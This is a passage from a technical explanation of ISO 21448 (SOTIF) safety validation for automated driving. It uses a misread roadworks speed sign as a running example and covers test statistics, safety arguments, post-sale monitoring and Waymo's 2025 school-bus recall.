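Developers can also leave the classifier unchanged and limit what the car does with its output. For example, they could prohibit automatic speed increases in roadworks and let the car only suggest a higher speed to the driver. If the car arrives at 60 km/h and misreads a 60 sign as 80, it won't speed up on its own. But if it arrives at 100 km/h, the same misreading still makes it slow only to 80 and pass the workers 20 km/h too fast.

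The rule also requires the car to recognise roadworks from evidence such as cones, barriers and signs. *Vision-Language Work Zone Intelligence* combines this evidence and smooths it over time, so that a single missed cone doesn't end the restriction. If the car doesn't detect the end of the roadworks, it stays at 60 on the open road until the driver intervenes.

Capping braking makes a sign misread as 30 km/h on a motorway less dangerous, because drivers behind have more time to react. However, the car then takes longer to slow down for a genuine limit. If it is travelling at 100 km/h and accepts a 60 km/h sign from 100 m away, it passes the sign at about 86 km/h with braking capped at 1 m/s², or about 69 km/h with a cap of 2 m/s².

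In one of ISO's examples of a restriction, low sun blinds the camera and the car continues with reduced authority, using radar and other sensors. This can work for keeping a safe distance from the vehicle ahead, but radar can't read speed limit signs, so developers still have to decide which limit the car should follow while its camera is blinded.

### Handing authority back to the driver

If the camera and map disagree or the wrapper's uncertainty is high, the car can prompt the driver to choose the speed. A driver who can read the dirty sign then corrects an error that the software couldn't. ISO requires that the driver be able to control the transition and that the transition itself add no risk. If speed control simply switched off, the car could slow unexpectedly in front of a lorry. ISO's options therefore include ending the function gradually or keeping it running in a reduced form.

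The driver also needs time. At 80 km/h, a driver who takes five seconds to look up and respond covers 111 m, which may be most of the way past the workers. Drivers would probably start to ignore frequent requests or switch the function off, and a car that accepted only readings with the lowest error bound in the experiment by Groß and colleagues would question roughly a third of its readings.

Conrad and Schildbach assume that if the flow of information to their motion planner can't be guaranteed, a Level 1 to 3 function hands over to the driver and a Level 4 or 5 function brings the vehicle to a safe state. A misread sign wouldn't trigger either response, because the false reading of 80 arrives on time and in the right format. An earlier component has to mark the reading as doubtful. Even then, a driverless car has no driver to take over, and stopping in a narrow lane beside roadworks could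 be dangerous, so continuing at the lowest plausible limit may be safer.

### Countering foreseeable misuse

ISO's measures against misuse include better information for drivers, a clearer interface, and systems that monitor and warn drivers. The manual for the roadworks car could warn that dirt can make the car misread a sign, but many drivers will never see that page. They are more likely to notice the dashboard, which could show whether the car has just read the limit or carried it over from a sign several kilometres back.

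A display can also mislead a driver who missed the sign. Showing a question mark in place of doubtful readings would avoid this, but it would also hide the correct ones. *Simulation-based Testing of Foreseeable Misuse by the Driver* (2025) uses a driving simulator to test an interface for a steering system, meant to tell drivers unambiguously what the system does and what state it is in. Patel and Jung (2025), in *Simulation-based application of Safety of The Intended Functionality to Mitigate Foreseeable Misuse*, propose criteria and a test procedure for judging whether such measures work. A similar test for signs could show drivers a false speed limit of 80 and measure how many correct it, which would also provide evidence for the controllability rating.

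If the driver-monitoring camera detects that the driver has looked at a phone for too long, the car can sound a warning or block any increase in speed. This reduces the chance that a wrong limit goes unnoticed, but false alarms may lead drivers to ignore the warnings. The camera also can't detect whether a driver who is facing the road has read the sign.

To keep a driver from misusing a motorway function in town, the car can check its position and block the function there. The driver then can't rely on it to notice a stop sign. But a positioning error between a motorway and the road beside it may cause the car to block the function where it is safe or allow it where it isn't.

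## Testing whether the remaining risk is low enough

Suppose the developers have retrained the classifier on dirty signs and added a map check. They still have to show that the car stays below its limit. The earlier example used an invented limit of 10⁻⁵ instances of speeding per hour. Clauses 9 to 11 of ISO 21448 cover this work, starting with the choice of test methods and validation targets.

ISO defines a validation target as a "value to argue that the acceptance criterion is met". The criterion limits the risk regardless of the test method, while a target specifies the result that a particular test must produce. One of ISO's examples is an endurance run of a set number of hours without hazardous behaviour. A criterion may need several targets, which depend on the market, since drivers in Finland and Spain pass different signs in different weather. Putze and colleagues note that a target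 can apply to any link in the causal chain. For signs, developers could count accidents, instances of speeding or misread dirty signs.

### Known and unknown scenarios

According to *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024), the standard requires developers to evaluate the risk of known scenarios explicitly and to use statistics-based testing to show that the risk from unknown scenarios is low enough.

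For known scenarios, Clause 10 has separate subclauses on sensing, planning, actuation and the integrated system. In the roadworks case, engineers could photograph dirty 60 signs and count the misreadings, feed a false 80 to the speed controller, measure how quickly the car slows for a correct limit, and drive the whole car past a dirty sign.

Abbaspour and colleagues recommend a separate target for each class of scenario. Suppose the car meets a 60 sign with this kind of dirt once in 1,000 hours, and the developers allot 2 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, a fifth of the limit, to this cause. The car may then adopt a wrong speed limit at no more than one in 500 such signs. If it passes about 1,500 different dirty signs without an error, that would show this with 95% confidence. The car would need 1.5 million hours of ordinary driving to meet that many, but a team that knows what to look for can find or make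 them in weeks.

Developers cannot design a test for a condition they have not identified, so for unknown scenarios they mostly have to drive and count the hazardous ones they encounter. The standard leaves them to decide how much driving is enough. According to *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023), the standard suggests 16 methods for evaluating residual risk but gives no figures for the number or probability of hazardous scenarios.

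### Hours without an error

The standard's own example of a road-driving target, in an annex, concerns automatic emergency braking that activates without cause. The same calculation works for speeding. If hazardous behaviour occurs at random and at a constant rate R, the probability of seeing none in T hours is e^(−RT). The developers choose T so that a car exactly at the limit would pass only 5% of the time:

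e^(−RT) = 0.05, so T = −ln(0.05) / R ≈ 3 / R

If test cars drive for T hours with no speeding caused by a misread sign, the 95% upper bound on the rate of such speeding is 3/T. Showing that the rate is below a limit of 10⁻⁵ per hour therefore takes about 300,000 hours with no such speeding. At an average of 60 km/h, that is 18 million km, and a hundred test cars driving eight hours a day would need just over a year. The stricter limit for a driverless car, 2 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, would take 1.5 million hours.

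Betschinske and colleagues report that, according to a draft of ISO/TS 5083, a technical specification for automated driving, a similar amount of test driving is appropriate for Level 3 systems and current Level 2 systems. They point out that the calculation above would give an infeasible target at the higher levels.

ISO 21448 does not require a particular confidence level. According to Betschinske and colleagues, the standard's example uses 67%, which would reduce the 300,000 hours to about 111,000, while 99% would raise them to about 461,000. They warn that lowering the confidence level without a good argument could look like negligence.

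A pass at 95% confidence means that a car whose true rate is at or above the limit had at most a 5% chance of passing. It does not mean that the car has a 95% probability of being safe. A good car can also fail. If its true rate is half the limit, it would still be expected to speed 1.5 times in 300,000 hours, so it has only a 22% chance of completing the test without speeding.

The developers can make the test fairer to good cars by allowing a few events and driving for longer. With k events in T hours, the 95% upper bound on the rate is

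R ≤ χ²(0.95; 2k + 2) / 2T

where χ²(0.95; 2k + 2) is the 95th percentile of the chi-square distribution with 2k + 2 degrees of freedom, which standard statistical tables list. For k = 0 this gives the 3/T bound again.

| Events allowed (k) | Upper bound on the rate | Hours needed for a limit of 10⁻⁵ | Chance that a car at half the limit passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 / T | 300,000 | 22% |
| 1 | 4.74 / T | 474,000 | 31% |
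| 2 | 6.30 / T | 630,000 | 39% |
| 3 | 7.75 / T | 775,000 | 46% |

The team has to choose k before it starts. If it plans for no events but extends the test to 474,000 hours after seeing one, a car at the limit gets a second chance to pass, and its overall probability of passing rises from 5% to 7.6%.

### After a failure

Developers who discover why the car misread a sign are unlikely to leave the cause in place. *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software* (Littlewood and Wright, 1997) starts from this situation. Operators of safety-critical software commonly demand the removal of every known fault, so a failure during the test leads to a repair, and someone must then decide how long the next test should be. ISO 21448 lists the paper in its bibliography, and Betschinske and colleagues identify it as the source of the standard's formula.

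Littlewood and Wright show that treating the repaired software as new and repeating the same test is not always conservative. This rule seems cautious because it discards all the hours before the failure, but it also discards the failure itself, which is evidence that the software was worse than its developers had hoped. Littlewood and Wright propose Bayesian rules instead. A Bayesian calculation starts with a prior distribution, which describes what the assessor believes about the failure rate before the test, and updates it with the results.

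In a simple version for signs, the assessor initially treats all rates as equally likely and gives no credit for the repair. The calculation then agrees with the chi-square bound, so one failure raises the required total to 474,000 hours. If the car first misreads a sign after 100,000 hours, the team has to drive another 374,000 without an error, so repeating the original 300,000 would not be enough. If the failure comes after 250,000 hours, another 224,000 are enough.

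One repair often changes the failure rate little, so giving it no credit is less harsh than it may seem. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou et al., 2025) cites a study of large IBM software systems in which more than 60% of the faults each caused a failure only once in 5,000 years of operation on average. If a hundred equally rare conditions make the car misread signs, removing one of them lowers the misreading rate by 1%.

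The choice of prior alone can shorten the required test. Jeffreys' prior, a common alternative to the flat prior, gives more weight to rates near zero and would cut the 300,000 hours to about 192,000. Betschinske and colleagues recommend the flat prior until there is an accepted way to justify another. The standard lets developers use knowledge from earlier vehicle programmes, but small changes to software, such as retraining a classifier, can alter its behaviour considerably.

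In sequential testing, the team calculates after each event whether to accept the car, reject it or continue testing, so it can carry on after a failure without invalidating the result. This method rarely shortens a test that goes well. Betschinske and colleagues calculate that, at 99% confidence, the best-known sequential test can finish before the fixed test only if the developers accept a risk of about 92% or higher that they will reject a car that is good enough.

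### Counting signs instead of hours

Since 300,000 hours is more than most teams can drive, developers look for ways to test the parts of the problem separately. *Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis* (Vaicenavicius, Wiklund and colleagues, 2020) describes a method that ISO later included in an annex. The rate of hazardous behaviour is the rate at which the car meets a demanding situation multiplied by the probability that it fails in one. The team can estimate the two factors from different data.

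Vaicenavicius and colleagues give the example of a car that brakes for stationary objects on a straight road. The target is less than one collision per million kilometres. To show that the car meets it, developers can demonstrate that objects appear less than once per 1,000 km and that the car misses fewer than one in 1,000 of them. If both true values are half of these limits, 15,922 test detections and about 26,500 km of road observations give each demonstration an 80% chance of success, at 90% confidence overall. Showing the same thing by driving alone would take at least 2.3 million km without a collision. They present the example as a teaching aid and do not claim it is realistic, since it treats unnecessary braking as harmless, for instance.

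Here is the same method for signs, with invented inputs. The car passes 20 signs an hour and misreads each one as a higher limit with probability p. The map check misses one such error in ten. Every error that gets past the map counts as hazardous behaviour:

R = 20 × p × 0.1 = 2p per hour

To keep R at 10⁻⁵, p must be no more than 5 × 10⁻⁶, or one misreading in 200,000 signs. This limit applies to all signs, while the earlier limit of one in 10,000 applied only to the few that would be hazardous to misread. By the same rule of three, the team needs about 600,000 independent readings without an error. At 20 signs an hour, that takes 30,000 hours, a tenth of the original test.

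This saving comes entirely from the assumption that the map catches nine errors in ten, not from counting signs. Without the map check, p would have to be ten times lower, and the team would need six million readings, which would again take 300,000 hours.

That assumption needs evidence too. The team could aim for 97.5% confidence on each factor, which gives at least 95% confidence in both together. This raises the number of sign readings to about 738,000. To test the map, the team would need 36 misreadings, and the map would have to catch all of them. But a camera that just meets its target misreads one sign in 10,000 hours, so collecting 36 natural misreadings would take 360,000 hours, longer than the test the team was trying to avoid.

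The team could provoke errors instead, by showing the camera dirty signs or inserting false readings along ordinary roads. Those errors might be easier to detect with the map than natural ones, which may be concentrated at roadworks where the map is out of date. Betschinske and colleagues describe a similar difficulty with emergency braking. One proposal is to estimate the second factor from recordings made with older vehicles, but this is valid only if the errors that lead to false braking have the same distribution in both data sets.

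If the camera and the map always fail together, the map catches none of the camera's errors and the rate is 20p, or 10⁻⁴ per hour. That is ten times the limit, even though the camera has passed its own test.

Engineers can include partial dependence in the calculation. Berk and colleagues' work on redundant sensors, as summarised by Betschinske and colleagues, compares a binomial model, in which sensors err independently, with a beta-binomial model, in which their errors can be correlated. *A conservative confidence bound for the probability of failure on demand* derives a bound for a whole software system from failure-free tests of its components, and reports surprising results on the worst-case effect of using diverse software. Engineers can't get the degree of dependence between a particular camera and a particular map from any of these models, so they have to measure it, preferably at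 roadworks.

### A hundred passes of the same sign

The 600,000 readings also have to be independent. Test cars tend to use the same roads, and if they pass every sign 100 times, the readings come from only 6,000 signs. A car that reads a clean, well-placed sign correctly on Monday will almost certainly do so on Tuesday, so the second reading adds little evidence.

Survey statisticians have a formula for such cases. If n readings come in groups of m, and ρ is the correlation between readings in the same group, they are worth about as much as

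n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. A correlation of 0 means that two passes of one sign have no more in common than passes of two different signs, and a correlation of 1 means that the result is the same every time. For 100 passes and a correlation of 0.5:

600,000 / (1 + 99 × 0.5) = 600,000 / 50.5 ≈ 12,000

With the equivalent of 12,000 independent readings and no errors, the upper bound on p is 2.5 × 10⁻⁴, fifty times the target. More passes of the same signs would hardly help, because at this correlation 6,000 signs can never count as more than 12,000 independent readings. To reach 600,000 independent readings in the same way, the team would need about 30 million readings over 1.5 million hours. The team would do better to pass 600,000 different signs once each, which is a reason to send test cars down new roads instead of round a fixed circuit.

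The formula was designed for averages and is only approximate for rare errors. The correlation also can't be estimated from a test without errors, so the team has to estimate it from conditions in which the classifier fails more often and assume, without being sure, that it applies to the test conditions too. Errors on different signs can also be correlated. A thousand LED displays of one make may all flicker in a way that the camera can't handle, and mud can cover every sign at one set of roadworks.

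Successive camera frames are even more closely related than successive passes. Vaicenavicius and colleagues point out that a perception system can make related errors even if it processes each frame separately, because the frames are alike. They therefore assume the worst case when arguing that a car is safe, which is that a car that fails on the easiest frame fails on all of them. They assume independent errors, the more favourable case for the car, when arguing that it is unsafe. For signs, the simplest precaution is to count a whole approach as one reading, however many frames it contains.

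Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, take a similar approach to a safety monitor that either allows or blocks a planned manoeuvre. They count the monitor's decisions instead of its sensor samples, and include only decisions made by one software version under one set of conditions, such as dry urban roads by day. Even then, they consider the decisions at best approximately independent. They use conservative Bayesian inference, in which the assessor states only a partial prior belief, for instance 90% confidence that the classifier meets its target. The method then uses the prior distribution that gives the least favourable result among those consistent with that belief. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) and *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent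 Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) apply this method to the independence assumption itself.

### Simulation, test tracks, recordings and roads

Manufacturers normally combine several test methods. Ploeg, de Gelder and colleagues (2021), in *Scenario-Based Safety Assessment Framework for Automated Vehicles*, propose a sequence for road approval in Singapore. Engineers extract scenarios from recorded driving, estimate how their parameters vary, and generate new test cases that emphasize the dangerous extremes. They run these in simulation and repeat some on a test track and on real roads. For signs, the parameters might be the height of the sun, the amount of dirt and the speed of the car.

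| Method | What it contributes for signs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Thousands of variations of what happens after a false 80 | A rendered sign may not cause the errors that a real one does |
| Test track | A real camera and real light, with dirt of the team's choosing | Few signs and simple surroundings |
| Recorded drives | The same images for every new version of the software | A new camera or mounting can make the images unrepresentative |
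| Road driving | Unlisted conditions, as often as they naturally occur | Enormous distances, and somebody has to know every true limit |

Simulation is most useful for testing what happens after the car misreads a sign. Engineers can insert a false speed limit of 80 at any point, then vary the traffic, the workers' positions and the driver's reaction time without endangering anyone. These simulations test the speed controller and the map check, and show how often the false limit leads to a hazardous event.

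Simulation is much weaker at showing how often the misreading occurs. Hoss, Scholtes and Eckstein (2021) conclude in *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* that real-world tests remain crucial because sensors interact with their surroundings in ways that are hard to reproduce. Traffic signs are not the main focus of their review, but they present the same difficulty. The camera image depends on how the sign's reflective coating returns headlight beams, how the windscreen bends the light, how the camera's exposure is timed relative to an LED's flicker, and whether any mud is wet or dry. A small error in simulating any of these could matter when a 6 and an 8 differ by only a few pixels.

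The team could check the simulator by photographing several hundred real signs, rendering the same signs under the same conditions and comparing the classifier's answers pair by pair. Equal error rates would not be enough if the classifier misread different signs in the photographs and the renderings. Even a good match on several hundred signs would be weak evidence about errors that occur once in 200,000 readings. Confirming a simulated rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶ by direct comparison would require about as many real readings as the simulation was meant to replace. Zhao and colleagues find that the field still lacks rigorous methods for measuring a simulation's fidelity and translating it into risk.

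A test track avoids the problem of rendering. The team can put up a real 60 sign, close the gap in the 6 with mud and drive past at different times of day. But they can't get fog on demand, and a bare track has none of the lorries, hoardings and parallel roads that cause false detections and wrongly applied signs.

Recorded drives are unusually well suited to testing sign recognition because signs do not move and the car mostly responds to them after reading them. The team can therefore run each new classifier on the same images and compare the errors. Recordings are less suitable for testing collision avoidance, because the new software may brake where the old software did not, and the later images then no longer match what the car would have seen. Betschinske and colleagues describe replaying recordings as common practice, but warn that a different camera, mounting position or even vibration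 can make old recordings unrepresentative. They found a 2021 press release for a product said to convert old recordings into what new sensors would have recorded, but no published details of how it works.

Hoss and colleagues also report an industry group's conditions for such tests. These include validating the replay equipment itself, using recordings that cover the operational design domain, and keeping test data separate from development data. Developers can easily break the last condition without noticing. If they find ten misread signs in a recording, retrain the classifier on them, and run the recording again, a result without errors is almost no evidence that the classifier reads other signs correctly.

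Every method except simulation also needs an independent source for the true speed limit. In 300,000 hours at 20 signs an hour, the cars pass six million signs, far too many for people to check. An automatic comparison with the map would flag most misreadings but miss those where the map is wrong in the same way, which are the same errors that the car's own map check misses. If the review finds only half the errors, a clean record gives an upper bound of 6/T instead of 3/T.

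How the team records the errors matters too. The team might log that the car had the wrong limit without recording whether it was too high or too low. Salako and Muhammad study the equivalent gap for a monitor whose log does not separate false alarms from missed dangers, and show that an assessor who tries to use such a log cautiously can still reach dangerously optimistic conclusions. For signs, the team could easily record the true limit, the adopted limit and the conditions for every error, but reconstructing them later would be difficult.

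### Scenarios nobody has listed

Many engineers doubt that any of this can deal with unknown scenarios, because there is no list of them to sample from. In a technical report on validating automated driving, ISO (2020) itself names "scenarios currently not known" among the main challenges. Zhao and colleagues argue that a team using scenario-based tests may cover every combination on its list and still have no estimate of the remaining risk, because coverage measures how much of the list the team has tested, not how often the car will fail. They add that such tests have no convincing rule for when to stop.

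Random test driving includes scenarios that nobody has listed, because a test car on ordinary roads encounters stickers on lorries and flickering lamps about as often as customers do. Suppose a thousand unknown conditions each make the car speed once in ten million hours. A test of 300,000 hours would have a 97% chance of missing any particular one. Together, though, they would cause speeding once in 10,000 hours, so the team would expect to see about 30 instances. The test can therefore put an upper limit on the total risk from unknown conditions while leaving nearly all of them unidentified.

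A bound on the remaining risk calculated from test drives applies to customers only if the test drives resemble theirs. If the test cars stay near the factory, avoid snow or rarely meet roadworks, the bound applies only to that kind of driving. It also does not cover people who alter signs on purpose, because they do not act at random.

To find errors faster, a team may want a test route with more roadworks than customers meet, and it can correct for the difference afterwards. Suppose roadworks signs are 1% of the signs in ordinary driving but 20% on the test route. Each misreading of a roadworks sign then counts as a twentieth of an error, and each misreading of another sign counts as about 1.24 errors. This technique, called importance sampling, is common in simulation. Betschinske and colleagues found no published case of its use to reduce road driving, partly because a route has so many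 properties that it is hard to tell how far it departs from normal. Leaving out hours when the function is switched off is a much safer way to reduce the driving.

Other methods could provide more evidence from each hour of testing. Stellet and colleagues, whose work on validation ISO cites, and several other groups suggest extreme value analysis. Engineers using this method measure how close the system came to an error and extrapolate from the near misses. For signs, they could record the gap between the probability assigned to the right label and the highest probability assigned to a wrong one. Researchers who applied the method to ordinary driving used far less data than a direct test needs and predicted collision rates consistent with accident statistics, although the results depended heavily on how they measured closeness. The method may not suit sign classifiers well, because a classifier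 can give a wrong answer with high confidence and no near misses beforehand.

The team can also estimate how much it has yet to discover. If one sign in 100,000 is of an odd type, the chance of finding none of that type among 300,000 independently chosen signs is about 5%. Hauer and colleagues use similar reasoning to judge whether a set of recordings is likely to contain all scenario types above a given frequency. This method doesn't cover rarer types or test whether the car reads the odd sign correctly. Vaicenavicius and colleagues concede that in a system whose workings nobody can inspect, brute-force testing may be the only way to anticipate a "perfect storm" of unfortunate conditions.

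*Aspects to consider while defining acceptance criteria and validation target* raises a different objection, that targets derived from crash databases support conclusions only about the mean. More hours of ordinary driving would not solve this, so the developers also need separate targets for known scenarios such as the dirty 60.

Betschinske and colleagues assessed ten ways to reduce road driving, including decomposition, sequential testing, recorded data and scenario-based tests, and concluded that none can fully replace it. A team that has driven 50,000 hours without an error by the planned launch can claim an upper bound of 6 × 10⁻⁵ errors per hour, six times the limit. The team must then keep driving or justify the remaining factor of six with arguments about maps and independence, which are harder to check than a count of hours.

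## The argument for release and monitoring after sale

A team that has 50,000 error-free hours when its limit requires 300,000 has to explain why it considers the car safe enough to sell. Clause 12 of ISO 21448 covers this explanation. As Betschinske and colleagues summarise it, the manufacturer reviews the documents from the earlier clauses, such as hazard lists and test results, and argues that it has achieved SOTIF. The recommendation for release depends on that argument.

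The standard leaves the form of the argument largely open. Putze and colleagues observe that its requirements, the sentences containing "shall", are abstract and appear only in the objectives at the start of each clause. The bibliography of the 2022 edition does list Goal Structuring Notation, a way of drawing a safety argument as a tree. A goal is a claim the team has to support, a strategy explains how the team splits it into smaller claims, and a solution is the evidence at the end of a branch. The team attaches context and assumptions to the claims that need them.

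### An argument for the dirty 60 sign

For the roadworks car, the top goal is that speeding caused by sign errors poses no unreasonable risk. The context is a car with automatic speed control, a driver responsible for watching the road, and the invented limit of 10⁻⁵ instances of speeding per hour. The strategy is to argue separately about known scenarios, unknown scenarios, misuse and operation.

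| Sub-goal | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| **Known scenarios:** the car adopts too high a limit at no more than one in 500 dirty 60 signs, and meets similar targets for other listed conditions | 1,500 different dirty signs passed without an error; equivalent tests for the other conditions | Dirt on the test signs resembles dirt on the road |
| **Unknown scenarios:** over all driving, sign errors cause speeding less than once in 100,000 hours | 50,000 hours in which the camera never read a limit as too high; tests of the map check | The map catches at least five in six camera errors |
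| **Misuse:** inattentive drivers don't push the risk above the acceptance criterion | A simulator trial with a false 80; tests of the driver-monitoring camera | Customers correct the speed as often as drivers in the trial |
| **Operation:** the manufacturer will notice a rise in sign errors and stop it in time | A monitoring plan; a rehearsal of a remote software restriction | Sign errors leave a trace in the data that the cars send |

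The assumption about the map is the most likely to fail. The test drives alone give a bound six times the limit, so the map has to catch five in six camera errors to bring the bound down to the limit. If half the errors happen at new roadworks missing from the map, the map can catch at most half of them, and the bound is still at least three times the limit. A reviewer could reasonably ask the team to provoke 17 camera errors at real roadworks, because a map that catches only five in six would catch all 17 less than 5% of the time.

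*When and How Severely* (2026) sets out a similar argument, with a goal, a strategy, evidence and assumptions, for a driving model that must handle sensor noise. A single noise limit for all driving proved too strict in four of six scenarios. The paper therefore gives each scenario its own limit and caps the share of severe outcomes. A sign-recognition team could tolerate more dirt where the speed limit drops from 70 to 60 than where it drops from 120.

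Carmakers may also buy sign recognition from a supplier that knows little about the rest of the car. ISO 21448 allows the supplier to work from assumptions about how the carmaker will use the component and how often its weaknesses may show. Conrad and Schildbach treat their motion planner this way and note that the carmaker must then check whether the assumptions hold in the whole vehicle. If the supplier assumed that its camera would only feed a dashboard display, its evidence may be far too weak for a car that accelerates in response to the same reading.

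### What ISO/PAS 8800 adds for machine learning

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), or ISO/PAS 8800, tailors and extends ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 for AI components such as the sign classifier. It is a publicly available specification, as was the first version of ISO 21448. ISO explains that it cannot set detailed requirements that would make the risk acceptably low, because AI has too many applications and changes too quickly. The document therefore focuses on principles for building an assurance argument for each project, and includes an example of how to structure one.

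One clause of the document is devoted to data sets, from their requirements and safety analysis to their maintenance. For the dirty sign, a data requirement might be to include photographs of partly closed digits from many different roads, with separate signs for training and testing. Another part of the document covers limiting how often an AI component produces output insufficiencies. At 20 signs an hour, and with a map that catches five errors in six, the classifier may misread at most one sign in about 330,000 as showing a higher speed limit.

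ISO 21448 has a separate subclause on the role of quantitative targets and qualitative arguments, and the argument for releasing the sign classifier needs both. In 50,000 hours the test cars pass about a million signs, and a million readings without a dangerous error would meet the target, provided that the readings are independent, the reference labels are right and the signs resemble those that customers pass. The team has to support these premises by explaining how it chose the routes and checked the labels. A purely qualitative argument is not enough either. Training on dirty signs is a good reason to expect fewer errors, but it doesn't show whether the remaining errors are few enough.

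Werling and colleagues object that ISO/PAS 8800 assumes somebody has already broken the vehicle's acceptance criterion down into error rates for the AI component, which they say is not the case for Level 3 systems. The specification does leave hazard and risk analysis to other standards, so it gives a manufacturer little help in converting 10⁻⁵ per hour into one sign in 330,000. That conversion depends on the doubtful assumption about the map.

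*A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) criticizes existing templates for such arguments because engineers have to fill them in and validate them by hand, which may not scale to systems with several machine-learned components. Sign recognition alone can have three: a detector, a classifier and a component that decides whether the sign applies.

### What companies publish

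Companies have published mostly the structure of their safety arguments rather than the data behind them. *Toward a Harmonized Approach* cites two examples from 2023, the robotaxi company Waymo's approach to determining the absence of unreasonable risk and the safety case framework of Aurora, which develops self-driving trucks. BMW's framework, which Werling and colleagues describe, is also public. An outsider can use such documents to check whether a company has considered a category of risk, such as misuse. To judge whether a particular car reads signs well enough, the outsider would also need the error rates, test hours and list of triggering conditions, which manufacturers usually keep confidential or show only to authorities.

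Researchers have been more open about a similar component. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) presents a safety case for a machine-learned part of a pedestrian emergency braking system and follows the SOTIF process.

### Watching for sign errors after sale

Clause 13 requires the manufacturer to define a process for monitoring its cars in use. According to Betschinske and colleagues, this includes checking whether the estimate of residual risk at release was accurate. Czarnecki and Kuwajima add that new problems go back into the SOTIF process.

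A misread sign rarely causes a crash, so the manufacturer needs signals other than crashes to detect misreadings. A driver who brakes just after the car has accelerated for a new limit may be correcting a misread sign. A disagreement between the camera and the map can also indicate a misreading, as can one car reading 60 where the previous ten read 80. Each signal has limits. Some drivers brake because of traffic, and if every car misreads a dirty 60 sign in the same way, comparing their readings won't reveal the error.

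Complaints can fill some of the gaps. VehicleFlaws' *NHTSA Complaint #11695584* reproduces one sent to the US road safety regulator by the owner of a 2024 Tesla Model 3 in Nevada. The owner said that an update had stopped the car from recognising an important speed sign, and feared that it could drive through a town at 75 mph (121 km/h). Nobody appears to have verified the complaint, but a manufacturer could check it quickly by running the old and new software on pictures of that sign.

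A large fleet soon provides more evidence than the tests before release. If 100,000 cars each drive an hour a day, they cover the 300,000 hours of the original test plan in three days. At the invented limit, this fleet would produce about 30 instances of speeding in a 30-day month. It would reach 40 or more by chance in fewer than one month in 20, so 40 would be a sensible trigger for an investigation. But if monitoring detects only half the cases, a fleet that speeds twice as often as the limit allows would still generate only about 30 reports a month. The manufacturer would miss the problem in most months, so it has to estimate how many errors its monitoring overlooks.

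Changes on the road can reopen the analysis even if the car hasn't changed. If a road authority introduces a new design for the 60 sign, the specification has a gap that did not exist at release, and the process starts again at Clause 5. A new roadworks layout might put the signs for two lanes side by side on one post, which would affect the decision about which limit applies to the car. The 50,000 test hours contain neither the new sign nor the new layout, so they provide no evidence about either. Until an update is ready, the manufacturer could block automatic speed increases wherever the road authority reports such a change.

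### Arguing for an update

A retrained classifier is a different classifier, so the road test of the old one doesn't automatically apply to it. If the camera is unchanged, the team can replay the recordings from the 50,000 hours through the new version. Suppose the old and new versions disagree on 400 of the million signs. People then have to check those 400 approaches. If none of the new answers is too high, the new version has also read a million signs without a dangerous error, provided the team kept the recordings out of its training data.

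The team still has to test the new sign design separately, and it has to retest the whole car because a better component can interact badly with an old rule. ISO/PAS 8800 covers the retraining, revalidation, reapproval and redeployment of AI components, and the continual re-evaluation of the assurance argument.

### Waymo and the school-bus stop sign

In 2025, a software update led Waymo's driverless cars to pass stopped school buses. A US school bus has a stop arm, a small stop sign that folds out from its side while children get on or off, and drivers must wait until it folds back. In *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), submitted to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator, Waymo reported that the cars slowed or stopped for the bus but then moved off too early, so the error was in planning rather than in reading the sign.

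Waymo had already designed its cars to avoid obstructing buses and other priority vehicles when a software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted other road users' behaviour. The software could then classify a waiting car as blocking the bus, or another priority vehicle, and drive it out of the way. Waymo says this behaviour appeared only with the new release. In ISO's terms, the stopped bus with its arm extended was at least part of the triggering condition. The insufficiency was arguably one of specification, because the software could prioritise keeping clear of the bus over waiting for it.

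On 22 September, Waymo's field monitoring detected a car that slowed to 5 mph (8 km/h) and then passed a school bus's extended stop arm. On the same date, a Waymo car in Atlanta drove around a bus close to disembarking students. A media report of the Atlanta incident prompted NHTSA to open an investigation on 17 October, as NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) records. In October, Waymo's engineers investigated a rise in such events and identified the cause. The company's Field Safety Committee decided on 30 October to release a fix ahead of the normal schedule, and Waymo installed it on all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November. On 2 December, its Safety Board decided on a recall after reviewing information including how often human drivers improperly pass school buses. Waymo reported 12 related citations and no collisions.

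These steps closely resemble the process in Clause 13, but there is little public evidence that the fix worked. NHTSA put Waymo's driving at about two million miles a week, so 12 citations between 25 September and 14 November amount to roughly one per 1.2 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that the fix had cut this rate to a tenth, Waymo would need about 36 million miles of ordinary driving without a citation, or 18 weeks. It began installing the fix six days after deciding to deploy it, so its evidence probably came mainly from tests of the known scenario. The recall report mentions "successful validation" without describing it. Acting quickly was reasonable because the old software was still passing buses, but tests of one known cause reveal little about others.

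The school district in Austin, Texas, counted 19 violations. Five of them came after Waymo reassured the district about software updates in a letter of 5 November, according to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*. Some of those five cars may still have had the old software, because the installation continued until 17 November. The district asked Waymo to stop driving at school pick-up and drop-off times, and an NHTSA official emailed the company to ask whether it would (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Waymo refused to suspend service and said it believed its fixes were sufficient (Axios, 2025, *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*).

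On 12 January 2026, another Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and asked a remote assistant whether the bus had active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms while students were boarding. This preliminary account comes from the National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Changing the rule about obstructing buses could not have prevented this incident, because the wrong answer came from a person. ISO 21448 includes remote assistance in its scope, so a safety argument for a car that uses it needs evidence of how often assistants answer wrongly.

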